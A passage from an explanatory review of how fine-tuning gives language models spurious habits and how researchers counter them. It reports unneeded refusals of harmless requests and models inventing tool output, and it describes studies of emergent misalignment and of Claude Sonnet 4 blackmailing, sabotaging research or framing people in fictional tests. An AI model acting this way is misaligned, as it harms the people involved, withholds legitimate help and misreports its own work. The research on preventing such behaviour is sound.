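The argument has limits. A report of a randomised trial can state a treatment's effect directly, so its reader does not need to know how many people normally take the treatment. Some of the questions may also lead to underestimates of what models have learned. In one, a model is asked whether a person of a certain age has ever used marijuana, and the share of "yes" answers is taken as its estimate of the rate. A model could have learned that the rate is 20 per cent and still answer "no" every time, because "no" is more likely to be right for any one person.

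### Would labelling the source help?

In pretraining, a web address or journal name at the top of each document might serve as an environment label, like the town's name in the ice-cream records.

Such a label would improve prediction, but better prediction doesn't mean the model has found causes. Given the town, a model could predict sales more accurately for people who chose to wear shorts, but it would still be wrong about people who were handed shorts. Next-token prediction rewards a model for learning each source's correlations, so the label could even make the model rely on those correlations more.

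Source labels become useful for causal learning if something, such as invariant risk minimisation or pressure to compress the data, pushes the model to rely on what stays the same across sources. The sources must also differ in substance. If a hundred websites repeat the same mistaken news story, their labels represent only one environment.

Labels worked well in Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment, where a four-letter code at the start of each string identified which of 59,049 systems it belonged to. Without the code, the model would have seen all the systems mixed together. Web text seldom has such precise labels. Two articles about the same drug may concern different doses and different patients, and the website's name does not show which doses or patients each article covers.

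A label for the type of evidence, such as "randomised trial" or "survey", would address confounding more directly. Xun's records marked each intervention as such, yet the model still followed the observations in many worlds. The two kinds of record seldom conflicted in training, so training did little to teach the model to give interventions priority. A fairer test of evidence labels would make such conflicts common in training, with the interventions always right, and then check in new worlds whether the model had learned to favour interventions.

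## Do fine-tuned language models pick up spurious correlations, and can this be steered?

Fine-tuning can add new confounding to what a language model learned in pretraining. Developers usually assemble fine-tuning data from many smaller datasets, each built to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. If the coding prompts happen to be more formal than the rest, the model may start answering formal questions with code. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace odd habits of language models to accidental patterns like this one in the data for post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining.

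### Habits from accidental patterns

When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. In 20 attempts at each wording, the model always rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?" It could evidently do the sum, so something in the phrasing must have triggered a habit of correcting the user.

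Murray and colleagues found such failures with an automated search. Their program combines features of prompts, such as a topic or a request for a one-word answer, and a language model writes prompts with those features. The program then scores the target model's replies and concentrates on the features that produced the worst ones. For Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, all 75 final prompts led the model to refuse a harmless request. These figures don't show how often ordinary users would see a refusal, because the program was looking for failures. But most of the failures persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts.

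The causes are easier to establish in Tülu 3, an open model, because its developers released all its fine-tuning data. It often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in over 100,000 of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples, and 93 per cent of the answers to such problems include the phrase.

Murray and colleagues trained new models on these examples mixed with similar ones from which they had removed the phrase, varying the number of each. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, so the behaviour did not come from pretraining. How often the other models used it depended on how many examples of each kind were in their fine-tuning data. If 30,000 training answers include the phrase and 10,000 do not, a perfect next-token predictor will use it 75 per cent of the time.

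Counterexamples can be more effective when the prompt contains a better rule for the model to learn. One of Tülu 3's datasets teaches it to challenge false assumptions, and about 250 of its prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding questions about true inventions reduced these denials, and the models still rejected over 90 per cent of the false claims. A model can use the truth of a claim to decide whether to accept it, but nothing in a two-part maths problem explains why some answers lack the phrase.

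Some habits also make the model less accurate. In one maths dataset, 23 per cent of the prompts contain LaTeX, a typesetting code, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other maths datasets. Many of the answers in that dataset use a Python tool that Tülu 3 cannot run, so the model invents the tool's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths questions without changing their meaning, the model used the tool 50 per cent more often and got fewer answers right.

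That habit persisted after reinforcement learning on maths problems, even though this training rewards correct answers. Greater size did not prevent the problem either, since the versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters were fine-tuned on the same examples and all learned the correlations that the researchers tested.

### Planted correlations

Researchers can plant a correlation so that they know which feature is spurious. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern. Each prompt listed the topics in the review, which made the correlation easier to learn.

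The mention of ambience narrows the rating to two or three options, but the model still has to read the review to choose between them. A model that judged sentiment correctly from the text would do well on both the training reviews and the reversed test reviews. But Llama was less accurate on the reversed reviews after fine-tuning on correlated reviews than after fine-tuning on uncorrelated ones.

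In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted the same kind of correlation in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then tried consistency training, which trains a model to give the same answer across different samples or wordings. Methods that train the model on its own selected or revised answers reduced its reliance on the correlation in only half of 173 runs, as expected by chance. A model that always gives higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience is already consistent, so making it more consistent does not expose the mistake.

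#### Three ways to fine-tune

The training method can also matter. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that also learn from bad answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises

L = −log σ(β [log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

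where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π₀ the original model, π the model in training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and β controls how strongly the training discourages changes from the original model. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, so the answers don't have to come in pairs. Its loss borrows from a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

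Shuieh and colleagues used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and planted a pattern in either 10 or 90 per cent of the training examples. The table gives accuracy on broader test data, averaged over the three models. Each cell shows the figure for 10 per cent first, then the figure for 90 per cent.

| Task and pattern in the correct training answers | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
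|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths: lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a passage: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage: come from its last 70 per cent | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a passage: are always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
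| Following instructions: use a tiny vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

DPO and KTO did better on maths, while supervised fine-tuning did better on most questions about a passage. But supervised fine-tuning fell from first place to last when 90 per cent of the correct answers were "no answer". On two other instruction tasks, nearly all the models failed, whatever the method.

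Most of the differences between methods are already present at 10 per cent, so they are weak evidence of which method resists spurious correlations. Some of the patterns are also harmless. A model that learned to put a date in every answer could still answer correctly, so its accuracy would not show that it had learned the pattern. The clearest damage came from "no answer", which replaces the right answer.

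The training settings differed too. Supervised fine-tuning went through the data three times, while the other methods went through it once, and its learning rate was four to seven times as high as theirs. DPO and KTO may have resisted the "no answer" pattern better partly because they changed the original model less.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

A developer who can't correct the training answers may still be able to change the prompts. In inoculation prompting, the developer edits the training prompts to ask explicitly for the unwanted trait and leaves the answers unchanged. Users later receive the trained model without this instruction. For the restaurant reviews, Wichers and colleagues added an instruction to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. Instructions that named an irrelevant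 feature, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a cleaner test of whether the instruction determines what a model learns. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same maths answers, written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, with one of two instructions in the training prompts. They then gave it ordinary English prompts. The model trained with "You always speak in Spanish" answered in English but still often used capitals. The model trained with an instruction to use capitals answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

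One explanation is that the instruction makes the trait more likely, and training pushes a model less towards answers that are already likely. Suppose a model would start its answer to an English question with a Spanish word only 1 per cent of the time, but an instruction to speak Spanish raises this to 95 per cent. The push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 minus that probability, so it falls about twentyfold (from 0.99 to 0.05), while the push towards capitals stays strong.

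Tan and colleagues tested this idea by first teaching a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments with restaurant reviews, instructions that produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing it later, with a correlation of 0.90.

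The technique also works on broader traits. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment in three datasets. A prompt worded much like an effective one, but that didn't mention faulty code, did not help.

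Inoculation can fail in several ways:

- Small changes in wording can matter. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced its later tendency to agree with wrong solutions, but "respond as if" was much less effective.
- The trait can return. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" still produced broad misalignment in an inoculated model, although they had not used that prompt in training.
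- The original model may refuse to show the trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to elicit harmful behaviour before fine-tuning, possibly because the model rejected harmful requests. Asking it to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

The developer also has to know which trait to name in the instruction. If ambience and food both predict the rating but only ambience is spurious, the developer cannot determine from the reviews which one to name.

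### Removing a concept from the model

Instead of changing the prompts, researchers can change what the model is able to use while it learns. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations, and a concept such as malice may correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, subtracting the part of h that lies along v gives

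h′ = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h = (3, 4) and the concept lies along the first axis, the result is (0, 4). Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this subtraction throughout fine-tuning. The model then has to learn the task without the concept, much as the driving model had to learn without the brake light when researchers covered the dashboard. Someone first has to find the direction and decide that it represents the unwanted concept.

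Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that the model may need the concept for legitimate reasons. Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and stops fine-tuning from making the model rely on the concept more than it did before. It also looks for the spurious factor without labels:

1. Fine-tune the model normally, storing the change to each weight matrix as a separate matrix ΔW.
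2. Find the strongest single component of each ΔW. It has the form uvᵀ, where v is the direction it reads from the input and u the direction it writes to the output.
3. Discard the first fine-tuned model and start again from the original. At each step, replace the gradient g with g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ, so that training can no longer push the weights along that component.

The method assumes that a spurious factor, such as a malicious tone, pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the overlap between the component they find and the true spurious one is at least

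1 − 2m / (a√r)

where a is the strength of the spurious push, m the strength of the task's average push, and r the number of directions over which the task spreads evenly. If the spurious push is five times as strong as the task's and the task has 25 directions, the overlap is at least 0.92. If the two are equally strong and the task has four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

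An experiment tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, treating writing insecure code as the skill to keep and emergent misalignment as the side effect to remove. The misalignment figures in the table exclude incoherent answers.

| Method | Needs a labelled concept | Misaligned answers | Insecure code in the coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
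| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

(Principal components are the main directions in which activations vary, and a sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into simpler features.)

GRASP removed the side effect with little loss of the skill. It worked less well on a small model fine-tuned on financial advice from Reddit, in which right-leaning posts were overrepresented. On unrelated political questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's probability of a right-leaning answer from 33.6 to 47.3 per cent, while GRASP limited it to 39.7 per cent. The model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both well below the original model's 1.69.

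#### Strong does not mean spurious

GRASP finds the strongest consistent change, but someone still has to judge whether it is unwanted. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, both traits appear in every answer, and the strongest component could represent either trait or a mixture. A developer who wanted Spanish and one who wanted capitals would have identical training data, so no method could identify the unwanted trait from the data alone.

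Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found a similar problem with methods that try to get true answers from a model without labels. They used statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods were good at identifying political leaning but bad at identifying true statements, because political leaning was the more prominent feature even when it was spurious to the task.

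A more cautious approach is to describe each suspected shortcut in words and test it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model propose surface patterns in text, such as the presence of the word "never", and write a short automated test for each one. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then edits examples to remove a pattern without changing the meaning, and checks whether the classifier becomes less likely to predict the associated label.

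This last step shows which patterns in the data a model uses. Of ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the older language model BERT used nine and its successor RoBERTa used six. The program also used the confirmed patterns to build balanced groups for last-layer retraining, which raised accuracy on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap, by up to 12.58 points. As with the image classifiers, this retraining works only if some examples break the pattern.

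### Training on reasons

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to learn the reasons for the companies' principles as well as how to behave. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) presents an Anthropic document that explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and says it is exploring training methods to teach them why its principles matter.

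In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared demonstrations with and without such reasons. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations with an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average share of cases in which it did so after different kinds of training.

| Additional training data | Misaligned actions |
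|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 demonstrations of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar demonstrations with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of demonstrations with such reasoning | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The conversations used 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of demonstrations. The quality of the conversations mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

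The demonstrations fit two rules, "refuse in situations like these" and "act ethically". The tests were similar enough to the demonstrations that both rules would usually produce the same action, so we can't tell from a low score which rule the model learned. A broader set of tests distinguishes the two rules better. Training on situations like those in the original tests did not reduce misalignment on the broader set, while the model trained to give advice did better overall than models trained on the demonstrations.

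Anthropic's cheese experiment separated two interpretations more directly, because the same preferences led to different values depending on the reasons the models had read beforehand. The comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* is larger and closer to how companies train their products, but the demonstrations with reasons may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behaved well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, as Tülu 3's unwanted behaviours had.

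These documents are the closest parallel to the agents that predicted explanations in the odd-one-out game. In both cases, a network learns to predict text about the reasons for an action and then acts differently without being given that text. Demonstrations with reasons are less similar, because the model may also write out its reasoning during the test. After training on the advice conversations, Claude considered blackmail, explained why it was wrong and rejected it. That reasoning could have improved its choice directly, as it could for the GPT-3 models that wrote a rationale before each label.

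Like the models in the cheese experiment, Claude could understand the reasons it read. But the agents' explanations described a particular object or choice, while a constitution mostly states general principles that the model has to apply to new cases itself.

Naming a feature during training can also make a model use it less, as in inoculation prompting. Agents that had to predict the word "triangle" relied more on shape, but a model whose training prompts asked for Spanish later used less Spanish. The agents had to produce the word themselves, whereas the instruction to speak Spanish was part of the input and accounted for a trait the model would otherwise have had to learn.

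Explaining values also differs from explaining causes, because a developer who explains why a model should accept human oversight is partly choosing which behaviour counts as correct. Experiments can test whether the model learned the intended principle but not, on their own, whether it was the right one to teach.

A model may also learn to recite a principle without adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution blackmailed less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the models still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.
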